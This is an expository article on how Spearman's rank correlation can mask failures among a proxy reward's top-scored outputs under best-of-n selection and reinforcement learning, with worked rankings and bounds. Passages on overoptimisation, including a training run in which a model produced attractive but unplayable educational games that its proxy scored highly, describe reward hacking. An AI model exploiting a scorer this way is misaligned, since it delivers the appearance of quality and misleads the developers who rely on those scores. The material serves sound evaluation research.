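# Whether Spearman's rank correlation hides failures among the top-scored outputs of a proxy reward

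## Proxy rewards, best-of-n selection and rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, rho, measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It runs from -1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, where the two are identical. Developers of AI systems often use it to check an automatic scorer. People and the scorer rate the same set of outputs, and developers treat a high rho between the two rankings as grounds for trusting the scorer. They then use mostly the top of the scorer's ranking, either keeping the highest-scoring outputs and discarding the rest or training a model to produce more outputs like them. A high rho over the whole set does not guarantee good agreement among the top-scored outputs.

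### Scores that stand in for human judgment

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, and some are better than others. To select the better outputs or to train a model, developers use a proxy reward, a score computed by a program that they hope tracks an output's true quality. Researchers cannot measure true quality directly, so they estimate it with something that played no part in the selection or training, such as new human judgments or answers that a computer can check, like the solution to an equation. Laboratory experiments also use a third measure, the gold reward, discussed below.

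Some proxy rewards come from a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date, and the human rater preferred the second answer. From many such choices, training fits a score r to each output so that the probability of a person preferring output 1 to output 2 is

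1 / (1 + e^-(r₁ - r₂)),

which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored output, and a gap of two points to 88%. Only gaps enter the formula. Adding the same constant to every output for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the training data pin down how outputs for one prompt compare with each other and leave the level of the scores free.

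The other common source is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that developers instruct to grade an output or choose between two. It needs no special training, although developers can give it some.

People use either kind of proxy mostly to save money and time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of the same judgment from a leading AI model at under a cent. Picking the best of 16 outputs by knockout takes 15 comparisons, so doing this for a thousand prompts would cost at least $15,000 with people and less than $150 with an AI judge. Training runs need far more judgments than that, and need them within seconds.

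Human preference data and AI feedback differ in more than price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has the reverse. Bias is the greater worry for anyone who plans to keep only the top-scored outputs, because noise averages out over many prompts, whereas a judge biased towards long answers will favour them every time.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and overoptimisation

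The simplest use of a proxy reward is best-of-n. The model draws n outputs for one prompt, the proxy scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing the model. Lambert notes that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation for each answer. If developers then train the model on the winning outputs, the procedure becomes rejection sampling. Successful implementations of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt.

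Reinforcement learning applies the same score as a training signal. The model writes outputs, the proxy scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective, which here takes the form

average proxy reward - β × KL(trained model, reference model).

KL divergence measures how far the distribution of the trained model's outputs has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Best-of-n can return only outputs sampled from the original model, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model produces and can make a kind of output common even if it was once too rare to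 appear in any sample.

Both methods can lead to overoptimisation, in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model earns a higher proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher reward no longer means better outputs. His examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare words that happen to raise the score when repeated.

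Plotting the rise and fall of true quality takes many human judgments, the expense that the proxy was meant to avoid. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Because the gold model imitates human raters imperfectly, the experiment shows what happens when a proxy departs from a known standard, but shows less about how far either model departs from human judgment.

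*CogEvol* (2026) provides a recent example from outside the laboratory. It describes a family of models that turn a short brief into slides or interactive web pages for teaching. The developers trained the models by reinforcement learning on a mix of fixed rules and scores from a vision-language model, which can grade a picture of the page. One training run produced educational games that looked convincing but could not be played. The developers then added a test that operates the page's controls and checks whether anything happens. On that test, games from the earlier model scored 18.8 and games from the released model scored 57.6. The share of pages that human testers found unusable fell from 25% to 10%. These figures compare two trained models, so on their own they do not establish whether playability fell during the first run or failed to improve. They do show that the proxy reward rated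 attractive but broken pages highly and that training produced such pages.

### Rho, tau and pairwise accuracy

Suppose a proxy and a trusted source each rank the same m outputs. For each output, let d be the difference between its two ranks. If neither ranking contains ties,

rho = 1 - 6Σd² / (m(m² - 1)).

The formula is a shortcut for computing the ordinary correlation coefficient on ranks instead of scores. Using ranks means rho ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so an output that narrowly beats the next counts the same as one that beats it by a wide margin. Because the formula squares the differences in rank, one output far from its proper place lowers rho more than several that are each one place off.

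A set of m outputs contains m(m - 1)/2 pairs. Kendall's tau is the share of these pairs that the proxy and true rankings order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the proxy gives the higher score to the truly better output. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that the proxy orders 80% of pairs correctly. A proxy that guesses at random has, on average, a tau of 0 and a pairwise accuracy of 50%.

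AI judges that grade in round numbers produce many ties, which need separate handling. For rho, the usual practice is to give tied outputs the average of the ranks they would have filled and then compute the ordinary correlation of the ranks, because the shortcut formula doesn't hold when there are ties. For tau, the usual remedy is a variant called tau-b. It is the number of pairs ordered alike minus the number ordered oppositely, divided by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs not tied in the first and second rankings.

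The effect can appear with only four outputs. If the proxy orders the worst two correctly, ranks them below the best two, and gives the best two the same score, five of the six pairs agree and one is tied. Tau-b is then 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91, and rho with average ranks is 0.95. Pairwise accuracy is 83% if the tie counts as an error and 92% if it counts as half right; neither equals (1 + tau-b)/2. Best-of-4 selection with this proxy picks the best or second-best output with equal probability.

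In an example with ten outputs, proxy A reverses the order of the best three and ranks the rest correctly. Proxy B does the same to the worst three. Selecting the highest-scored output therefore gives the third-best output under A and the best under B.

| Output | True rank (1 = best) | Rank by proxy A | Rank by proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 |
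| e | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| f | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| g | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| h | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| i | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| j | 10 | 10 | 8 |

For proxy A, the rank differences are 2, 0 and -2 among the first three outputs and zero elsewhere. The sum of their squares is 8, so rho is 1 - 48/990, or 0.95. Three of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is (42 - 3)/45, or 0.87, and pairwise accuracy is 93%. Proxy B has the same differences in other rows, and its rho, tau and pairwise accuracy are the same because neither rho nor tau depends on where in the ranking the mistake lies. But if a system scores all ten outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, proxy B returns output a, the best of the ten, and proxy A returns output c, the third best.

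Ranks don't measure how much proxy A's mistake harms the user. The harm is negligible if a, b and c are nearly equal in quality, but if a is the only correct answer of the ten, the user gets a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

### One correlation as the test of a scorer

Researchers often support a proxy reward by reporting its rank correlation with human ratings. *EgoForge* (2026) presents a first-person video generator trained with scores from a vision-language model as the reward. Its developers compared the total reward with the average rating each video received in a blind human study, and found a rho of 0.80 and a tau of 0.66. They fairly conclude that videos with higher reward tend to get higher human ratings. When they repeated the training with a different judge model, the tuned system still outperformed the untuned one. However, the correlations describe the tendency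 across all the rated videos, while training pushes towards the videos with the highest reward. With a rho of 0.80, the ordering among those top videos can be good or bad.

Some reports judge rho against a fixed threshold. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares reward models for robots with human preference ratings on 1,000 randomly chosen test cases. Its own model reached a rho of 0.42 when it scored outputs one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. In pairwise comparison, it was the only model of its size to pass 0.50, which the report treats as the conventional threshold for a strong correlation. There is no agreed convention, and on published scales in other fields, "strong" starts at about 0.7 or at 0.85 and 0.55 is moderate. A more useful threshold would depend on how developers plan to use the scores, because a reward model with a given rho may be good at weeding out bad outputs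 but poor at finding the best one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes that teams commonly compute one global correlation and, if it is around 0.5, often assume that the judge is safe to optimise against. A global correlation also pools outputs for different prompts, whereas best-of-n compares only outputs for the same prompt. Some evaluations are closer to best-of-n because they avoid this pooling. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses pairwise accuracy as its main measure and also reports rho and tau-b, by default computing each within a single query before averaging over queries. All three statistics still give a mistake among the worst outputs the same weight as a mistake among the best, so proxies A and B would tie on this benchmark too.

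### Weaker agreement at the top and falling quality

People who distrust rank correlation as a test of a proxy reward may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Claim (a) is that the proxy reward agrees less with true quality among the top-scored outputs than among outputs in general. If so, a developer gains less from increasing n, the number of outputs drawn, than the overall correlation would lead them to expect. Claim (b) is that the true quality of the selected output falls as n grows, in which case the developer should stop at a smaller n.

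Both claims hold for proxy A. Suppose the ten outputs have quality scores from 10 for the best to 1 for the worst, and best-of-n draws n different outputs at random. A single draw has an average quality of 5.5. With n = 5, there are 252 possible draws. Output c is present in 126 of them, and proxy A picks it, for a quality of 8. In 70 draws, c is missing and b is present, so the proxy picks b, for a quality of 9. In 35, both are missing and it picks a, for a quality of 10. The other 21 draws contain none of the three. The average over all 252 is 8.44. With n = 10, c is always present, so the proxy picks it and the quality is 8. Expected quality therefore rises to 8.44 and then falls to 8, even though proxy A has a rho of 0.95. With proxy B, it rises to 10.

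Proxy C ranks the worst five outputs correctly and places the other five above them in random order. On average, its order within the top half is uncorrelated with true quality, so (a) holds in an extreme form. Rho averages 0.88 over the random orders. But the expected quality of the pick never falls as n grows. It rises from 5.5 at n = 1 to 8 at n = 6, when every draw must include at least one output from the better half, and then stays at 8.

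Proxy A does at least as well as proxy C at every n from 1 to 10, despite its decline. Claim (b) is about whether quality rises or falls as selection gets harder, and a proxy can still be the better one to use even when quality is falling.

Ordinary noise produces the same separation. Gao and colleagues work through a model in which the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected gold reward of an output with proxy reward p is

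p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward. The selected output is usually worse than its score suggests, because the score is partly luck. But expected gold reward keeps rising with p, so picking from a larger sample always helps on average, and claim (b) is false in this model. Claim (a) is true because the top-scored outputs have similar proxy rewards, while their gold rewards vary around the line as much as anywhere else. Within this group, proxy reward is therefore a less reliable guide to which outputs are better.

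Measurements on real scorers indirectly support (a). In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The correlations dropped markedly when they kept only responses of similar quality, and also when they kept only those on which the raters disagreed most. These subsets are not the top-scored outputs, so the result bears on (a) by analogy. If the best-scored responses to a prompt are also close in quality, the scorers will probably have the same difficulty with them. The result has no bearing on (b), because correlations within a narrow range of quality would fall for a sound proxy too.

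Claim (b) requires a stronger kind of failure. Quality can fall as n grows only if, in some stretch of the proxy's ranking, higher-scored outputs are on average worse than those just below them, as in the first three rows for proxy A. Independent normal noise cannot produce that. Because the gold reward turned downward in their experiments, Gao and colleagues also conclude that the errors of their proxy reward models must either follow some other distribution or depend on the outputs in a way that independent noise does not.

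## What best-of-n selection takes from a ranking

If part of the proxy's ranking is reversed, the harm depends on how often best-of-n selects an output from that part, and a short formula gives this frequency exactly.

### The best-of-n identity

For a single prompt, an output's proxy percentile, u, is the probability that a new output sampled from the model has a lower proxy reward. The quality curve Q(u) is the average true quality of the outputs at percentile u. We assume for now that no two outputs have the same proxy reward.

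One random output is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1. Best-of-n draws n of them independently and keeps the one with the highest percentile. This winner lies below some level t only if all n outputs do, which has probability t × t × ... × t, or t^n. Differentiating t^n gives the density of the winner's percentile, n u^(n-1). Once the winner's percentile is known, its expected quality is Q(u), because the losing outputs carry no further information about it. Averaging Q over the possible percentiles of the winner gives

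V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n-1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the same identity by considering a single output. An output at percentile u wins if the other n - 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(n-1). Any of the n outputs could win, so this probability is multiplied by n. The paper calls the result standard and credits the set-up to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Statisticians have an older name for the quantity that V(n) averages. When items are sorted by one measurement, the top item's value on a second measurement is the "concomitant" of the maximum. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) lists selection procedures among the uses of concomitants.

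With n = 1, the weight n u^(n-1) equals 1 everywhere, so V(1) is the average quality. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the top of the ranking. Half of all winners come from above the 84th percentile at n = 4, the 96th at n = 16 and the 98.9th at n = 64. At n = 64, about one winner in 850 comes from the bottom 90% of the ranking.

The identity depends on the proxy's scores only through their ranking. Replacing every score s by e^s, or by any other increasing function of s, doesn't change the percentiles, so V(n) stays the same for every n. A reward model can therefore greatly exaggerate the quality of the outputs it ranks highest without harming best-of-n, provided the right outputs are at the top. Reinforcement learning, however, is affected by the size of the gaps between scores. The identity also holds when averaged over prompts, with Q replaced by its average.

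The weight n u^(n-1) has a second meaning. It is the factor by which best-of-n returns outputs at percentile u more often than the model itself writes them. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which is log n + (n-1) × (average of log u). Under the best-of-n weights log u averages -1/n, so the divergence is

log n - (n-1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 3.17 nats at n = 64. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching a large one takes a great many draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

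Researchers long quoted this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-n can always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model rarely repeats an output in n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for an essay. It fails for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was already far off at around n = 20.

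The identity also shows what one more draw is worth. An extra output changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the pick then moves from the old winner's percentile to the new one's. For any level u, the chance that the current winner lies below it and the new output above it is u^n × (1 - u). Gui and colleagues show that V(n+1) - V(n) is the sum of all the small rises and falls of Q, each multiplied by this chance. Because the chance is never negative, V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The chance is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the value of the 65th draw depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 98.5th percentile.

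### Rho is the recovery of best-of-2

We can connect the identity with rho by measuring true quality in percentiles as well. Let X be an output's proxy percentile and T its true percentile, meaning its percentile when outputs are ranked by true quality. Both are uniform between 0 and 1. A random pick then has an expected true percentile of 1/2, and best-of-n with a perfect proxy has one of n/(n+1). An average percentile equals a win rate, because an output at the 80th percentile beats 80% of fresh outputs. Beirami and colleagues explain n/(n+1) by imagining n + 1 draws, with n going to best-of-n and one to an opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins n times in n + 1.

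Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, define rho for a whole population as 12 times the covariance of the two percentiles. Since each percentile averages 1/2, this is

rho = 12 E[XT] - 3,

where E stands for the average over outputs. For n = 2, the identity weights each output by 2X, so V(2) = 2 E[XT]. Substituting one into the other gives

V(2) = 1/2 + rho/6.

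At n = 2, a perfect proxy's pick averages 2/3, a gain of 1/6 over a random pick. A proxy with correlation rho gains rho/6, so rho equals the recovery of best-of-2, the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers. A proxy with a rho of 0.8 delivers 80% of that gain, and its pick averages 0.633 instead of 0.667. Over many prompts, the same relation holds if rho is computed within each prompt and then averaged.

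Pohle and colleagues give another formula for rho that explains the result without algebra. In it, one output is compared with a second on proxy score and with a third on true quality. Rho is three times the difference between the probability that these two comparisons agree and the probability that they disagree. In terms of selection, if the proxy picks the higher-scoring of two outputs, the pick is truly better than a new third output with probability 1/2 + rho/6. The probability that the pick is truly better than the output it was chosen over is a different quantity, the pairwise accuracy.

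A similar link holds for n = 3, with a different coefficient, Blest's rank correlation nu. Blest devised it for judged Olympic events, where agreement about the medal places matters more than agreement about the lower places. Rockel (2026) writes it as nu = 12 E[X²T] - 2 in *Rank weighting and asymmetry in Blest's rank correlation*. The identity gives V(3) = 3 E[X²T], so V(3) = 1/2 + nu/4. A perfect proxy gains 1/4 at n = 3, so nu is the recovery of best-of-3, provided the extra weight goes to the top of the proxy's ranking. Nu can change when the two rankings swap roles. Nu can also differ between pairs of rankings that have the same rho. *A General Class of Weighted Rank Correlation Measures* (2020) compares a ranking A with two others, B and C. A agrees better with B at the top and with C at the bottom, but rho is 0.416 for both pairs.

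The pattern continues. Each n calls for the average of X^(n-1) × T, and rho supplies only the first of these averages.

### What rho guarantees for larger n

Rho still sets limits on the later averages, and the identity makes it possible to work them out. Write W for the weight n X^(n-1). W averages 1 and T averages 1/2, so the gain over a random pick, V(n) - 1/2, is the covariance of W and T. Rho fixes the covariance of X and T. The useful step is to split W into a straight-line function of X and a remainder R that is uncorrelated with X:

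W = 1 + [6(n-1)/(n+1)] × (X - 1/2) + R.

The slope in square brackets is the covariance of W and X, which is n/(n+1) - 1/2, divided by the variance of X, which is 1/12. Multiplying it by the covariance of X and T, rho/12, gives the straight-line part's contribution to the gain, (n-1)/(n+1) × rho/2.

R contributes its own covariance with T, which rho doesn't determine. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size, because no covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations. T also splits into a straight-line function of X and a remainder, and only the remainder can covary with R. Its standard deviation is √((1 - rho²)/12). W has variance (n-1)²/(2n-1), and subtracting the variance of its straight-line part leaves R with a standard deviation of (n-1)(n-2)/((n+1)√(2n-1)). If the two remainders work against each other as strongly as the inequality allows, the result is

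V(n) ≥ 1/2 + (n-1)/(n+1) × [rho/2 - √(1 - rho²) × (n-2)/√(12(2n-1))].

At n = 2, the second term in the brackets is zero and the bound is exact. As n grows, the first term stays constant while the second grows roughly with the square root of n, so the bound eventually stops guaranteeing a gain over a random pick. Setting the brackets to zero and solving for n shows that rho guarantees a gain as long as n is less than 3/(1 - rho) - 1.

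| Rho | Exact V(2) | Highest guaranteed quality | Last n with a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.583, at n = 2 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.633 | 0.661, at n = 4 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.650 | 0.716, at n = 5 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 0.658 | 0.763, at n = 7 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 0.665 | 0.847, at n = 13 | 298 |

These are minimums, and most proxies will do much better. With a rho of 0.9 and n = 16, the minimum is 0.62 and a perfect proxy would reach 0.94. A developer who knows only that rho is 0.9 can't tell where in that range the system will score.

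The lower bound above is also slightly too low, because a uniform T usually can't take the exact shape that Cauchy–Schwarz allows for. Rockel determines every value of nu that is compatible with a given rho, which gives an exact range for V(3). When rho is 0.9, the true minimum of V(3) is 0.709, while the bound gives 0.697.

Rockel also identifies the single ranking that reaches the minimum. For a rho of 0.9, the proxy ranks outputs perfectly up to about the 54th percentile. True quality then rises twice as fast as it would under a perfect proxy and peaks at the 77th percentile of the proxy's ranking. After that it falls, so the outputs with the highest proxy rewards are only a little better than average. This is a clear example of claim (b), because true quality falls over nearly a quarter of the ranking while rho is still 0.9.

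With a rho of 0.5, moving from two draws to three can lower quality, because V(2) is always 0.583 but V(3) can be as low as 0.574. This cannot happen when rho is 0.57 or more.

Pairwise accuracy yields a guarantee of the same kind, and this one is published. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, start from the share of output pairs that the proxy misorders. The weight n u^(n-1) is never more than n, so misordered pairs can come up at most n times as often under best-of-n as under random sampling. The true win rate of best-of-n is therefore at least n/(n+1) minus n times that share. They also prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that can only draw outputs and read their proxy rewards. They judge methods by win rate, which depends only on order.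 Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they judged methods by expected reward and assumed a small squared error in the scores.

### A reversed top and a misplaced bottom

Bounds describe the worst case. Two invented rankings, simple enough to calculate in full, show how differently the top-scored outputs can fail even when rho is high.

Suppose the proxy ranks everything correctly except the best share c of outputs, which it puts in reverse order, so the worst output in that group gets the highest proxy reward. Then rho = 1 - 2c³ and tau = 1 - 2c². If c is one tenth, rho is 0.998 and tau is 0.98, even though the order within the top tenth, the only part that matters for large n, is completely reversed.

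V(n) rises to 0.926 at n = 25 and then falls towards 0.9, the true percentile of the output with the highest proxy reward. Both claims about the top hold, but the decline is less than three percentile points. Even with unlimited draws, the selected output is better than 90% of what the model writes.

Reversing the worst tenth instead gives the same rho and the same tau. At n = 2 both proxies lose exactly the same amount against perfect ranking, about 0.00033, as they must if rho is the recovery of best-of-2. At n = 4 the proxy with the reversed bottom loses less than 0.00001, and its loss approaches zero as n grows.

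The reversed top does little harm when quality is measured in percentiles, but it can do more under other measures. Suppose the outputs are answers to a hard problem and only the best 5% are correct. The proxy still has a rho of 0.998 with the full ranking, but it puts all the correct answers between the 90th and 95th percentiles of proxy score, with wrong answers above them. Best-of-n returns a correct answer when its winner falls in that band, which has probability 0.95^n - 0.9^n. The success rate rises from 5% for a random pick to 26% at n = 13, then falls below the random rate to 3.6% at n = 64. Sriraman and Block make the related point that a small share of misordered pairs limits the loss in win rate but not the loss in expected reward.

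In the second ranking, the proxy gives its highest scores to the worst share e of outputs and orders everything else correctly. One can picture a judge that a particular kind of nonsense reliably fools. The bad outputs move from the bottom to the top and all the others slip down by e, which gives

rho = 1 - 6e(1 - e)

V(n) = n/(n+1) + (1-e)^n - (1-e).

When e = 0.01, rho is 0.94 and pairwise accuracy is 98%. Expected quality peaks at 0.82 when n = 9. By n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the bad 1%, and expected quality has fallen to 0.52. From n = 69 on, selecting by the proxy is worse than picking at random, and at n = 256 the selected output is at the 8th percentile of quality on average.

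| n | Perfect proxy | Best tenth reversed (rho 0.998) | Worst hundredth scored highest (rho 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.824 |
| 25 | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.749 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.520 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.082 |

For this second proxy, the bound from rho guarantees a gain over a random pick up to n = 49. The actual gain lasts until n = 68, so the bound is not wildly pessimistic. The bound from pairwise accuracy guarantees a gain only up to n = 23.

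Rho can also understate how well a proxy selects. A proxy that orders the best tenth of outputs correctly and reverses the remaining nine-tenths has a rho of -0.46, so anyone screening proxies by rank correlation would reject it. It does do worse than a random pick from n = 2 to n = 5. But at n = 64, almost every selected output comes from the correctly ordered top tenth, and quality is 0.984 against a possible 0.985. Khalaf and colleagues call this early decline followed by improvement "reward grokking".

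None of these rankings comes from a real scorer. Failures at the top were rare in the pools of real outputs that Gui and colleagues examined, and all of them occurred in code generation.

### One bad output in a thousand

Actual tests use a limited pool of outputs for each prompt. If the pool holds m outputs and q_j is the quality of the one with the j-th lowest proxy reward, best-of-n from the pool has an expected quality of

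Σ C(j-1, n-1) / C(m, n) × q_j,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The output in place j wins when the draw includes it and the other n - 1 come from the j - 1 outputs below. The calculation for proxy A, with its 252 possible draws, was an instance of this formula. OpenAI recommends the same estimator because one pool with known qualities serves for every n up to m, with no need to repeat the sampling.

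Suppose the proxy ranks a pool of 1,000 outputs perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. That output is 999 places from its correct rank, and each of the others is one place off. The squared differences add up to 999,000, so Spearman's rho is 0.994. A developer who scores the whole pool and keeps the top-scored output will always get the worst one.

With smaller draws, the outcome depends on whether the draw includes the bad output, which happens with probability n/1,000. Expected quality peaks at about 0.94 near n = 31, and at n = 500 the proxy is no better than picking at random. In a pool of m outputs, the same mistake gives rho = 1 - 6/(m+1), which approaches 1 as the pool grows. No threshold for rho below 1 can therefore rule out a proxy that picks the worst output available.

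### When a defect at the top becomes visible

In each of these cases, the damage appears over a particular range of n. The winner comes from the top share d of the ranking with probability 1 - (1-d)^n, which is at most n × d. Gui and colleagues use this to show that if two quality curves differ only in the top share d, their values of V(n) differ by at most that probability times the full range of quality. For d = 0.01, the difference is at most 4% of the range at n = 4 and up to 63% at n = 100. A defect in the top share d therefore has little effect when n is far below 1/d and most of its effect once n is well above 1/d.

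Quality can start to fall before n reaches 1/d, as it did at n = 9 for the proxy that scored the worst hundredth highest. This happens because the benefit of extra draws fades quickly. Going from n draws to n + 1 improves a perfect proxy's pick by 1/((n+1)(n+2)), or roughly 1/n². The bad hundredth lowers quality by about 0.01 with each extra draw, so the gain and loss balance near n = 10. For a bad share e, quality peaks near n = 1/√e and collapses around n = 1/e. The single bad output in a thousand fits the same rule, with a peak near n = 31 and a return to chance at n = 500.

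If a ranking has defects at several depths, V(n) may turn more than once. Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q. Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for any bounded true reward the expected quality under best-of-n is either monotone or has a single turning point. This holds when Q turns at most once, but it is false in general. The proxy that scores the worst hundredth of outputs highest becomes a counterexample if the best 1 in 100,000 outputs are put back above them. Quality still peaks at 0.82 near n = 9 and falls to about 0.02 at n = 1,000, but it then recovers to 0.64 at n = 100,000 and almost 1 at n = 1,000,000.

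A test with small n is therefore weak evidence about large n. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve measured up to some number of draws cannot rule out a later fall, however steadily it rises. Suppose a proxy ranks outputs perfectly except for the 1 in 10,000 it scores highest, which are worthless. A developer who tests it with 32 outputs per prompt will find an average quality within 0.0032 of a perfect proxy's, but with 10,000 outputs per prompt, 63% of the proxy's picks are worthless.

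## Which scoring errors make the top fail

Invented rankings show the effect of a defect at the top, but in a real proxy such defects come from errors in the scores. Whether the errors cause them depends on how common very large errors are and which outputs have them. In the simplest case, the normal model of Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error.

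### Normal errors and a constant discount

Measure true quality and proxy reward in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the ordinary correlation between the two, computed on the values themselves and not on ranks. An output with proxy reward s then has an expected quality of r × s. Best-of-n keeps the output with the largest s, so

expected true quality of the pick = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

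The expected maximum is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, and it grows without limit, roughly as √(2 log n). A proxy with r = 0.9 therefore achieves 1.38, 2.26 and 2.92. Recovery equals r at every n. A poor proxy wastes most of the draws. With r = 0.5, for example, best-of-100 does slightly worse than perfect selection from six outputs.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The constant discount is the law's mildest form, called regressional, in which luck inflates the winning output's score. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

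In the normal model, rho is almost the same number as r. Under normality, the two comparisons in Pohle and colleagues' three-output formula for rho have a correlation of r/2, and two normal variables with correlation c share a sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. Substituting this into the formula gives

rho = (6/π) arcsin(r/2).

Under the normal model, r and rho never differ by more than 0.02. For example, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a rho of 0.48, and an r of 0.9 to a rho of 0.89. A rho of 0.9 therefore predicts a recovery of 91% at every n. This prediction depends almost entirely on the normal assumption. Without it, a rho of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any gain over a random pick once n exceeds 28.

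Claim (a), weaker agreement at the top, shows up in this model as a shrinking overlap. Take the outputs with the highest proxy rewards and count how many belong to the equally large group of truly best outputs. For r = 0.9:

| Share taken from the top | Also in the true top share | Average true quality | Average with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 54% | 2.40 | 2.67 |
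| 0.1% | 44% | 3.03 | 3.37 |
| 0.01% | 36% | 3.56 | 3.96 |

The overlap keeps shrinking as the group gets smaller. Its limit is the coefficient of upper tail dependence, which is zero for normal variables whenever r is below 1. Average quality still rises in every row, so the shrinking overlap alone doesn't show that the proxy is failing at the top. An overlap of 44% in the top thousandth is also 440 times what would be expected by chance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption that error is independent of quality, also describes cases where the correlation goes to zero while the expected value of the goal goes to infinity.

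A large tail dependence coefficient does not guarantee good selection, because it measures what share of the top-scored outputs are excellent and ignores how bad the others are. If half of the top-scored outputs are always the very best and half the very worst, the coefficient is one half, but the top-scored outputs are on average no better than one picked at random.

### What an extreme score is evidence of

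Gui and colleagues keep the error independent of quality but let it take other shapes, and they assume that quality has a best and a worst possible value. They prove that the behaviour of best-of-n at large n then depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

- With normal errors, expected quality keeps rising towards the best possible value.
- With Laplace errors, whose probability density falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of size, quality rises to a plateau below the best value and stays there.
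- With heavy-tailed errors, which thin out more slowly than any exponential, quality eventually returns to the average of a random pick. If selection helped at any n, there is therefore a best n, and drawing more than that is eventually harmful.

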